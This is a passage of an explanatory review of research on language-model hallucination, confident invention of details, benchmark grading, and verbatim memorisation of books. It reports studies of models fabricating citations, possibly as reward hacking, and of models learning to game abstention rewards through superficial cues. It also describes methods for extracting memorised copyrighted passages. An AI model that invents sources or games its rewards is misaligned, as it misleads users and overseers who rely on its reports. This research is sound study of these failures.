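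The internal states just before the answer also differed. In layer 25, the states for different people had an average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two states point in the same direction) of about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated hallucinations, but about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. The states for unassociated hallucinations reflected the wording of the sentence more and the person less, which would explain why a probe can learn to recognise them.

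Correct answers were more common for more popular people, but associated hallucinations also made up a larger share of the errors, rising from about 1% for the least popular people to nearly 30% for the most popular. A model will therefore probably make fewer mistakes about a well-known document than about an obscure one, but a larger share of them may be the kind that detectors miss.

Suppose the law blog mentions that the public has 30 days to lodge an appeal under the charter. A model might then give 30 days as the charter's notice period for meetings, when the correct figure is 21. Because the number 30 is in the charter, the error would resemble successful recall inside the model. A model with no trace of the charter might answer "14 days" only because many public bodies give 14 days' notice. These examples extend the results by analogy, since the experiment covered only short facts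 about people and two fairly small base models.

### When the right answer scores too low

A wrong answer does not prove that the right one is absent from the model. In March 2026, two researchers at the company Intuition Machines looked for the right answer inside models at the moment they began to give a wrong one. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, start from the way a model picks a token. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The selection margin compares the right token with its strongest rival:

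M = z(right) − z(rival)

Here z(right) is the logit of the first token of the right answer, and z(rival) is the highest logit of any other token that contains a letter or a digit. M is positive when the right token ranks first and negative when another token does.

Suppose the charter dates from 1987, and that the model treats each year as a single token. Asked for the date, it gives "1987" a logit of 11.2 and "1985" a logit of 11.9:

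M = 11.2 − 11.9 = −0.7

A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its logit, so "1985" is e^0.7, or about 2.0, times as likely as "1987". A model set to take the most likely token will answer "1985" every time, while one that samples from the probabilities will answer "1987" about half as often as "1985".

Ruscio and Thompson put 500 PopQA questions to each of eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each model failed on between 358 and 426 questions, meaning that it did not rank the expected first token first. For each failure, they took the model's internal states from 40% to 90% of the way through its layers and passed them directly to its output stage, skipping the remaining layers. They called the right token readable if its best score beat the best score of every decoy. The decoys were up to eight first tokens from other answers to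 the same type of question, so a question about a birthplace had other birthplaces as decoys. This made it harder for a token to pass merely because it was the right kind of word.

This method found that 23.2% to 41.8% of failures were readable, depending on the model. A version that corrects for a known bias in the middle layers gave 33.3% to 42.5%, and a trained probe gave 27.2% to 30.8%. The same probe trained on random labels still marked 10.0% to 14.9% as readable, so part of the probe's result comes from chance and the design of the test. All three methods agreed on only 9.8% to 16.0% of failures. Some wrong answers clearly occur while evidence for the right one is present, but the measured proportion depends heavily on the method.

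The researchers then changed the model's final internal state so that it supported the right token as strongly as in a typical successful answer. This put the right token first in 83.0% to 92.2% of failures, whereas a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. Setting the rival's support to its typical level in successful answers put the right token first in only 2.6% to 7.6%. Most failures therefore seem to involve too little support for the right token rather than unusually strong support for the rival. The results were less consistent in five newer Qwen 3 models, where strengthening support for the right token put it first in 47.0% of failures for the smallest model and 85.4% for the largest.

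These edits cannot correct a model in practice, because the researchers have to know the right answer before they can support it. The edits also do not identify what originally went wrong. Readable failures were no easier to repair than others, and when the researchers paired readable and unreadable failures with similar margins, the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models. A readable answer therefore does not necessarily mean that the model was close to getting it right.

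Getting the first token right did not usually produce a right answer either. After the edit, the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0% of the failures, depending on the model. Several names can begin with the same token. If the charter gives appeals to the Review Panel, a model that starts with "Review" can still write "Review Board".

For 18 to 45 questions per model, the right token ranked first with one prompt layout but not with another. The layouts differed in small ways, such as "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:". The researchers copied the internal state from the successful prompt into the failing one, three quarters of the way through the layers, and let the model finish. The right token then ranked first in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases, compared with at most 12.0% when the copied state came from a different question. The samples are small, but the results support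 Jang and colleagues' finding that a model can have learned a fact and still fail to retrieve it when the form of the request changes.

The current figures replace those in an earlier version of the paper, where the analysis applied one processing step to the final state twice and so distorted every measurement taken there. In that version, supporting the right answer almost never helped in one model, Qwen2.5-3B. In the corrected analysis, which also uses different prompts and questions, the success rate for that model is 90.7%. Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn their earlier division of models into two types.

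### What the model supplies instead

The example of the two years does not show where "1985" came from. One possibility is that models fall back on whatever is most common. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Popular but Wrong* by comparing wrong answers with the correct ones they replaced. They asked six models, the newest from the Qwen2.5 family, about the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and its association with the subject of the question by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both.

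About 40% to 70% of wrong answers were more popular than the correct one, and 20% to 40% appeared alongside the subject more often than the correct one did. Most wrong answers met at least one of these conditions. The researchers suggest, for example, that a model might name a film's producer, who is strongly associated with the film, instead of its director.

A range of 40% to 70% is weaker evidence than it may seem. If wrong answers came at random from the same pool as right ones, about half of them would be more popular than the answer they replaced. The medians for GPT-3.5 also differ sharply by subject:

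| Wrong answers from GPT-3.5 | Films (director) | Songs (performer) | Basketball players (birthplace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median popularity of the correct answer | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Median popularity of the answer given | 5 | 39 | 186 |
| Distinct answers as a share of all wrong answers | 79% | 82% | 13% |

When the model named the wrong director for a film, that director was typically much less famous than the right one. For basketball players, it repeatedly gave the same well-known cities, and its accuracy was lowest on these questions. So a model may fall back on popular answers when it knows very little about the subject, as in the case of Brenda Johnston and Portland. The film errors must have some other source. The results are correlational and again rest on a proxy for the training data.

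Ruscio and Thompson tested the effect of frequency more directly. They averaged a model's final internal state over all 500 questions, which removes most of what is specific to any one question. In 66.9% to 82.1% of failures, this average state already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and it tended to give common tokens higher scores. But when the researchers removed the part of the state associated with frequency, the right token came first in only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures; in the rest, it still had too little support.

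In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues reported stronger evidence that fame alone does not explain such errors. They tested the newer models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, each with less and with more reasoning. Each of the 2,925 questions described a scientist in terms that fitted two similar people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. When the models could choose only between the two names, they picked the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. Many of these errors came from models that correctly answered separate questions about the deciding fact.

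In all eight settings, models were wrong less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, judged by page views, page length and links on Wikipedia. The wrong scientist was the more famous in 61.3% of all questions, but in only 44.6% to 57.1% of those the models got wrong. With more reasoning, for example, GPT-5.2 was wrong 8.2% of the time when the wrong scientist was the more famous, and 13.5% of the time otherwise. A simple preference for famous names would have produced the opposite pattern. A likely reason is that models know more about famous people, including the facts that rule them out.

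Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from links between a particular person and a particular attribute, such as an award, an institution or a field. They illustrate this with a description of a physicist who did *not* formulate the theory of special relativity, where the choice is between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. The theory is so closely linked to Einstein that a model may pick him despite the "not". Their mathematical account treats this as a competition between two paths, each made up of a cue in the prompt and the relation that the cue brings up. Under their assumptions,

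P(wrong answer) / P(right answer) ≳ π(wrong path) / π(right path)

where π is the frequency of a path in the training data and ≳ means "at least roughly". If the misleading path was ten times as common in training as the correct one, the wrong answer should be at least about ten times as likely.

The inequality depends on the strong assumption that nothing in the prompt shifts the balance between the two paths. But the fact that rules out one scientist should shift it. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption suits cases in which the two cues rarely appeared together in training, and that a model may avoid the error where the cues did appear together. They could not observe the training frequencies or the paths inside these commercial models, so their account of specific associations is a plausible explanation of the errors that they have not tested directly. The task also differs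 from filling a gap in a document, because the models had to choose between two names and could not abstain or invent a third.

Together with the results on associated hallucinations, this means that the source of a wrong detail depends on how much the model has retained, as in the contrast between 14 and 30 days for the charter's notice period. No experiment described here has tested this on the clauses of a single document, where the competing details may all be equally obscure.

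### When the prompt supplies one correct fact

A model may also be given part of the answer. Lathkar (2026), in *Anchored Confabulation*, reports that one confirmed fact can make a model sound more certain on questions where its answers are poor. The main experiment used 160 questions from the MuSiQue dataset, each requiring three facts in sequence. One might ask which river flows through the birthplace of a book's author, so the model must find the author, then the birthplace, then the river. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received passages from an ordinary text search, along with none, one, two or three of the correct answers to these steps.

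A program then scored the confidence of each answer from its wording. Phrases such as "I believe" lowered the score, and a high density of names raised it. Lathkar also labelled each question by whether a more elaborate search, which follows links between entities, had led to a better answer than the ordinary search. The result is an AUROC. If one question is drawn at random from those where the elaborate search did better and another from the rest, the AUROC is the chance that the model sounded more confident on the first. A value above 0.5 means that the model's confidence was misleading, because it tended to be higher where the ordinary search had done worse.

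| Confirmed facts in the prompt | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 |
| 1 | 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.595 |
| 3 | 0.536 |

Lathkar argues that a single confirmed fact acts as an anchor. The model follows one line of reasoning, fills in the remaining steps from its weights, and writes a fluent, specific answer. When it has all three facts, it doesn't need to fill anything in.

The rise in AUROC from 0.613 to 0.656 is small for a sample of this size. The labels divide the questions into groups of 99 and 61, which by a standard approximation gives each AUROC a standard error of about 0.04, roughly as large as the rise. Using the same questions in both conditions may make the comparison somewhat more precise. But Lathkar gives significance levels for the difference between each of the four values and 0.5, which do not establish that one value is higher than another.

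The AUROC also does not measure how often the model was confidently wrong. Lathkar fixed the labels using the answers given without any confirmed facts, so a question could keep its label even if the added fact enabled the model to answer it correctly. A confirmed fact also often contains a name, and repeating that name in an answer may raise the wording-based confidence score even if the model is no more certain.

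The rise also failed to appear in several variations of the experiment:

- Without retrieved passages, one fact lowered the AUROC from 0.594 to 0.534.
- On questions with two steps, it went from 0.682 to 0.676, and on questions with four steps from 0.672 to 0.649.
- With Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.616 to 0.591.
- When Lathkar rescored Sonnet's original answers with a fuller measure of confidence, it fell from 0.616 to 0.589.

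Claude Haiku 4.5's score on the fuller measure did rise with one fact, from 0.614 to 0.662. On the simpler measure, its AUROC fell with one fact and then rose with two. There was also a hint of the effect in a test that did not depend on hedging or names, in which Lathkar sampled three answers per question from GPT-4o and measured how far they agreed. One confirmed fact increased agreement slightly on the questions where the ordinary search had done worse and hardly at all on the others, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

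From these results Lathkar derives an "Anchoring Threshold Law", under which a chain of n steps needs n/3 confirmed facts, rounded down, to set off the effect. For four steps, the formula predicts a weak rise with one fact, but the measured value fell. The prediction for six steps is untested. Because the formula is built around one modest rise, it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a law.

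Even if the effect is real, it concerns a fact in the prompt, not one stored in the weights. Someone who asks about the charter's notice period and correctly mentions that the Review Panel hears appeals would supply such a fact. But if the assistant had no search results, the question would more closely resemble the condition in which a confirmed fact lowered the AUROC. A detail recalled from the weights might also act as an anchor, because once the model writes it down, it becomes part of the text the model continues. A test of this would compare a model's answers to the same questions with and without first having recalled a correct detail.

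## Why invented details are stated without doubt

A model that wrongly gives the charter's notice period as 30 days writes the same kind of sentence as one that correctly recalls 21.

The best-known explanation comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Three of its four authors work at OpenAI. They argue that pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text, leads to errors even when the training data contains none, and that the usual tests then reward models for guessing. They call any plausible falsehood a hallucination, so their argument covers confabulations and other errors.

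### Errors from pretraining

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not retained a person's birthday cannot work it out from other people's. To show why pretraining leads to errors on such facts, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. They imagine a test that mixes statements from the training text with an equal number of random errors. A language model can take this test if one counts any statement above a set probability as one the model judges valid. They prove that

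error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgement rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

where the error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training text. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Pretraining also tends to make δ small, since otherwise simply scaling some of the probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions. A base model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce false ones.

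How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the analysis predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The analysis builds on Alan Turing's method of estimating how much remains unseen from the share of items seen exactly once. The charter's notice period, which appears only in the charter, is one of these rare facts. However, the prediction applies to a class of facts, not to any single one.

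The errors are not inevitable. A system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to anything else would make none, but it would be very bad at predicting ordinary text.

The proof covers only errors, but it also suggests why they sound certain. A base model that gives "30 days" a probability of 40% will write it in about 40% of its attempts. Each attempt still reads like a charter or an article about one, and such texts state notice periods without hedging. The uncertainty becomes visible only when several attempts are compared, as with Kalai's birthday.

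Models do hedge elsewhere, though not always because the evidence is weak. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 75 argumentative essays by language models with 150 by people. The models' essays used phrases that sound hesitant but don't tie the claim to any evidence at twice the rate of the human essays. The prompts had told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may explain some of the difference.

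### How tests reward a guess

Later training could teach a model to abstain when its probabilities are low, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare models discourage this. Most of these tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, which beats abstaining however small p is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for abstaining, but may still score abstaining below a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

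A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs k points, the average score for a guess is

p − k(1 − p)

Guessing is worthwhile only above a confidence level t if the penalty for a wrong answer is k = t/(1 − t). For a level of 75%, the penalty is 3, so a guess at 60% confidence scores 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average. The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which does not fit its own formula.

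| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

Suppose a model reliably knows 15 of the charter's 40 points and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the others. If wrong answers carry no penalty, it scores 15 by abstaining on the rest and an average of 20 by guessing. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing lowers the average to −40. Under the usual grading, a model with partial recall gains more from guessing than one that knows nothing about the charter, because it guesses right more often.

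This argument does more to explain why a model answers at all than why its answer sounds certain, because the proof compares answering with abstaining. A hedged guess such as "I am not certain, perhaps 21 days" could still earn the full point from a grader who looks only for the number. Such grading doesn't reward the hedge, but it doesn't necessarily penalize it either. The unhedged wording may come more from pretraining than from grading.

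Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026), they call such tests "open rubric" evaluations. They propose converting established benchmarks to this format, because specialised hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers compete on.

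### Would people use a model that abstains more?

The main objection to having chatbots admit uncertainty is commercial. In the Live Science essay *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to even 30% of their questions. Xing adds that guessing is also cheaper, because checking whether an answer is certain enough takes more computation.

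The 30% figure is speculative. Xing presents it as a conservative estimate based on the paper's analysis, but the paper's 20% is a hypothetical figure about birthdays and does not describe what people ask chatbots. An open rubric would also let the rate of abstention vary by product. A quiz app could ask for a best guess, which means a confidence threshold of zero, while a legal service could demand 90% confidence. On computing costs, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article to the first version of the paper, argues that a model needs much less computation to judge its confidence than to be accurate. These points weaken the objection, but they can't show how users would react to more abstentions, and a company that fears losing users still has a reason to prefer confident answers.

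Hao Peng of the University of Illinois expects that models trained to say "I don't know" would also learn to exploit the reward for doing so, according to the American public broadcaster KRWG (2026). Refusing every question would not work, since refusals earn zero under the proposed scoring. But a model could learn to refuse in response to superficial cues, much as Qwen3-1.7B seemed to refuse questions because they mentioned a recent year.

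### Evidence from invented citations

The grading argument shows what a model trained to maximise its score should do, but not that such training caused the invented details people see. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for evidence of that causal link in citations, where an invented reference looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

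Naboulsi registered the predictions in advance and put 900 questions about American case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some base and some further trained. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had none, so any source a model gave for the last third was invented.

Further training raised the rate of fabrication from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the further-trained models but not in the base models, and the effect of asking differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Asking for citations also raised fabrication by 12.6 or 28.4 points more than asking for an equally long answer did, depending on the version of the analysis. Naboulsi then trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, without information about which references existed. It preferred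 the further-trained models' output 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations.

But further training did not raise fabrication more on the questions where inventing a source was most tempting. That increase was the prediction that would best have distinguished reward hacking from other explanations. Ordinary instruction-following could explain the other results, since a model that has learned to follow instructions will try to supply references when asked. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", and a proper test would have to change the reward during training. Some of the measured fabrication rates are also too high because the automated checker sometimes failed to find works that exist.

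Further training made Llama 2 abstain more often, but these results complicate that finding. The same stage of training can teach a model both to decline some questions and to comply with requests it cannot properly fulfil.

### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can also encourage invention when those examples contain facts new to the model. Gekhman and colleagues studied this in 2024. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as hallucinations first becoming less frequent and then more frequent.

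A plausible explanation is that each training example teaches a way of answering as well as a fact. If developers train a model to answer "21 days" when its weights hold no information about the charter, they reward it for giving a precise answer without any basis for one. It may then do the same when asked about other documents, so even correct training examples could make a model less truthful about whatever they don't cover.

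### Specific answers where a vaguer one would be true

A model with partial recall can give a less specific answer instead of inventing a detail or refusing to answer. For example, someone who half remembers a charter might say that meetings need a few weeks' notice. Under the norms the philosopher Paul Grice described in 1975, cooperative speakers give as much information as the conversation requires, but assert only what they know. When they can't do both, they can make a less specific claim. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) call this a Gricean retreat in *Toward a Gricean Retreat* and examine whether language models make it.

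The researchers used Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, because its training data is public. They collected facts such as the birthplace of the cyclist Allan Peiper and had another model invent similar names. In a sample checked against the training text, the median real name appeared 112 to 1,989 times, depending on the type of fact, and the median invented name appeared at most twice.

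A linear probe on the model's activations at the end of a name distinguished real names from invented ones, with an AUROC above 0.9 in models with more than 2 billion parameters. This extends Ferrando and colleagues' finding to another family of models, with a direct check on what the models had seen. A second probe, on the activations just before the answer, predicted whether the answer would be specific, such as "Victoria", or generic, such as "a region in Australia". It did no better than chance in the early layers but became accurate in later ones.

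The models nevertheless gave specific answers in the great majority of cases, whether the person was real or invented. A model's first word might have committed it to a place name that it then had to finish, so the researchers also compared the probabilities the models assigned to complete answers that were either vague but correct or specific but wrong. The larger models favoured the specific answers, and the smaller ones favoured the vague answers. More context about the person strengthened the preference for specific answers, even though the context did not contain the answer.

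This second test is weaker evidence of a bias towards specific details than the free answers are. Some of the vague answers, such as "his hometown", give almost no information about where a person was born, and a model may give them a low probability simply because people seldom write them.

Nobody had trained the Pythia models to please human raters or to score well on benchmarks, so the grading argument cannot explain their preference. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that the larger models picked it up from online text, whose writers usually aim to inform and therefore name things. This supports the idea that confident detail begins in pretraining. The probes show only that the activations contain information about familiarity and about the coming answer, and the models may have no mechanism that connects the two.

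### Training a model to be only as precise as it can

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, tried to create such a connection by fine-tuning. Because of Gekhman and colleagues' result, they avoided teaching the models new facts and built the training answers from what each model could already produce:

1. They asked a model 20 times for a fact about a well-known person, such as Einstein's date of birth.
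2. They found the most precise value that at least 16 of the answers supported. If the answers disagreed on the day and month but all implied 1879, the value was 1879.
3. They rewrote the model's answers to give that value. If the answers shared no value at any level, the training answer became "I don't know".
4. They fine-tuned the model on the results.

They also added questions about other subjects, each with correct answers at several levels of precision, such as "Alistair MacLean", "a Scottish novelist" and "a novelist". For these, they used the most precise correct answer that the model ranked above 20 decoys.

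To measure whether the resulting answers were useful, the researchers gave wrong answers −1, abstentions 0, and correct answers a value between 0 and 1 that rises with their precision. For a date, the value is

log(1000/w) / log(1000 × 365)

where w is the length in years of the period that the answer names. A correct day earns 1, a correct year about 0.54 and a correct century about 0.18. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of getting the day right and a 95% chance of getting the year right. Naming a day scores 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 on average, while naming only the year scores 0.95 × 0.54 − 0.05, or about 0.46.

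The table shows results for people who were not in the training set, with the usefulness scores multiplied by 100. A vaguer answer counts as accurate if it is true.

| Before → after fine-tuning | Dates: accuracy | Dates: usefulness | Places: accuracy | Places: usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 13.8% → 56.0% | −73.5 → 3.5 | 31.1% → 47.6% | −34.1 → 9.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% → 69.5% | −23.8 → 29.6 | 44.1% → 31.9% | −12.0 → 4.8 |
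| Qwen3.5 9B | 61.0% → 70.1% | 20.0 → 37.5 | 40.2% → 65.4% | −19.3 → 12.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% → 62.6% | −2.6 → 15.5 | 59.5% → 61.0% | 19.2 → 16.5 |

All four models improved on dates, but some of the gain in accuracy comes from leaving out the day. Cutting all of Ministral's original dates down to the year would have raised its accuracy to 74.5%, higher than fine-tuning did. But its usefulness would have been only 15.0, because the cut also removes correct days and months. For Gemma, the same cut scored higher on usefulness than fine-tuning, at 29.9 against 15.5.

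Vaguer answers give the reader less information, and the method does not always make models more truthful. The researchers also compared answers to other types of question, which the training had left out. They preferred a correct answer to an abstention, an abstention to a wrong answer, and the more precise of two correct answers. By these rules, the three smaller models did better after fine-tuning, but the original Gemma won 46.6% of its comparisons and the fine-tuned version won 14.1%. In 916 of the original's 1,103 wins, it abstained and the fine-tuned version answered wrongly. The researchers suspect that requiring only 80% agreement encouraged the model to answer too often.

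A generic reply such as "an author" also won more often than it lost against every model, fine-tuned or not. A rule that puts avoiding errors first can therefore strongly favour answers that tell the reader almost nothing.

The method also relies on agreement between answers, but answers can agree and still be wrong. If a model answered "30 days" in 18 of 20 attempts because it had confused the charter's notice period with its appeal deadline, fine-tuning would reinforce the mistake. Training to refuse also failed to catch such associated hallucinations reliably. The method is harder to apply to the charter, too, because many of its clauses lack the obvious levels of precision that dates and places have. A model unsure which panel hears appeals could answer "a panel", but a reader would probably have assumed that much.

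### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy alone cannot show whether any of these remedies works, because a model that refuses to answer two-thirds of questions can be as accurate as one that invents answers to two-thirds of them. The model that invents answers is far more likely to mislead.

*The Character of Confabulation* describes this difference in terms from clinical psychology. In 1987, Kopelman studied patients with Alzheimer's disease and patients with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder. He distinguished spontaneous confabulation, which is confident, elaborate and coherent, from provoked confabulation, a briefer wrong answer to a direct question. To apply the distinction to a model, the paper measures how widely the model's probabilities are spread over possible tokens, how much it elaborates, and how far its stated confidence differs from its actual confidence.

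The paper applies these measures to 200 answers to trivia questions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that can write out its reasoning before it answers. Without reasoning, the model refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning, it attempted every question and got 17% right, but it confabulated on 66%. The paper classes 29% of the answers as spontaneous confabulations and 37% as provoked. Comparing accuracy alone would show the improvement but miss that the model went from refusing most questions to inventing most of its answers.

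The clinical labels "spontaneous" and "provoked" fit less well than the basic contrast. Every trivia question is a direct question, so the labels reflect the style of an answer more than what prompted it. The automatic labels agreed substantially with hand labels on 50 examples (κ = 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the results come from one very small model.

Figures for commercial models show the same contrast. In September 2025, OpenAI published results from the GPT-5 system card, a developer's report on how a model performed in testing. The results compare two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns apply the penalties discussed earlier.

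| Results per 100 questions | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52 | 22 | 26 | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1 | 24 | 75 | −51 | −201 |

The older o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. The newer model still answers too often for a test that penalizes wrong answers. It was right on only 46% of the questions it attempted, so it would have scored better by refusing them all.

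More recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis. Live in the Future, an undated blog, quotes hallucination rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. All three are 2026 models, and newer ones have since followed. The blog also gives GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and concludes that the model produces 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. That conclusion must be mistaken, because it treats 57% and 86% as shares of all questions, and they add up to more than 100%.

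The 86% makes sense if it is the share of wrong answers among the questions GPT-5.5 did not answer correctly. On that reading, the model answered 57% of all questions correctly and about 37% wrongly, and abstained or gave an incomplete answer on about 6%. Claude Opus 4.7 would have given a wrong answer to about a third of the questions it did not answer correctly and mostly abstained on the others. The blog's accuracy figures for Claude and Gemini are their scores on a different index, so they can't be used to work out how many wrong answers either model gave overall.

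## Testing whether a model recalls the wording

A model's recall of a particular document has to be tested separately, because an overall hallucination rate does not measure it. The wording is the easiest part to test, because anyone with a copy of the document can check the result. A tester gives the model the start of a passage, lets it continue, and compares the continuation with the original. For the charter, the tester could supply the first half of the famous sentence from the preamble and check whether the model writes the second half.

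In the usual test, the opening (the prefix) and the text that should follow (the suffix) are each 50 tokens long, or roughly 37 words. The model picks the most probable token at every step and passes only if all 50 tokens match the suffix. Researchers call a passage memorised if the model's weights encode it, and extractable if the model can also reproduce it. The test suits base models best, because chat assistants tend to respond to a fragment of text instead of continuing it. A tester has to ask an assistant for the next lines.

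### Why one attempt is not enough

A model can fail the usual test on a passage that it reproduces quite often. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B took the most probable token at each step, its continuation differed slightly from the novel. That continuation had a probability of 14.8%, compared with 14.3% for the exact text. The test would record a failure every time, but if the model sampled its tokens, it would write the exact text in about one attempt in seven.

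The probability of a whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 90% will therefore produce all 50 in only about 0.5% of attempts. Over n independent attempts, the chance of getting the exact passage at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.01, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

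| Probability per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 14.3% | 14% | 79% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Repetition helps only if the model samples, since a model that always picks the most probable token gives the same continuation each time. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can instead run the original passage through the model once and multiply the probabilities of its tokens.

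A reader without the original gains much less from 100 attempts. If p is 0.01, one of them will be right on average, but the other 99 will probably read just as well, and nothing in the text shows which one is right.

### When a match counts as evidence

A model can also write words that match a document without having memorised them. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the example of "two cups on the table", which might come from a particular novel but is also ordinary English.

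Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how much the length of the match matters. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the public training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones exactly. It should not have seen the later passages in training, so ordinary predictability could account for about a quarter of the apparent recall. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single passage, which was probably in the training data after all.

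The same comparison also shows when a prompt gives the answer away. When the researchers asked the chat version of OLMo 2 to repeat a passage word for word, it succeeded with 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of passages that were not in its training data, so its success on the training passages was no evidence that it remembered them.

A low minimum match length can produce high recall figures. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, counting every run of at least five matching words. Cooper rejects these figures because such short runs may be coincidences or may come from the prompts, which summarised the passages. The paper describes controls that put chance matches well below its results, but its own breakdown shows that 77% to 90% of the counted words, depending on the experiment, were in runs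 of only five to nine words. Cooper accepts the longest runs, which extend to hundreds of words, as genuine.

### Uneven recall of books

Most studies of memorisation report an average over random passages from the training data, which hides large differences between documents. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) examined books one at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers have used for training.

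For each book, the researchers moved a 100-token window forward ten characters at a time, which gave about 27,000 overlapping windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They gave the model the first half of each window and calculated the probability that it would produce the second half. A passage counted as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. They did the same with books published after the Llama models' training cutoff, and only copyright notices and popular quotations reached the threshold.

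Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table compares the first Harry Potter novel with *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey. It shows the share of each book that lies in passages the model would reproduce with at least a given probability.

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
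|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
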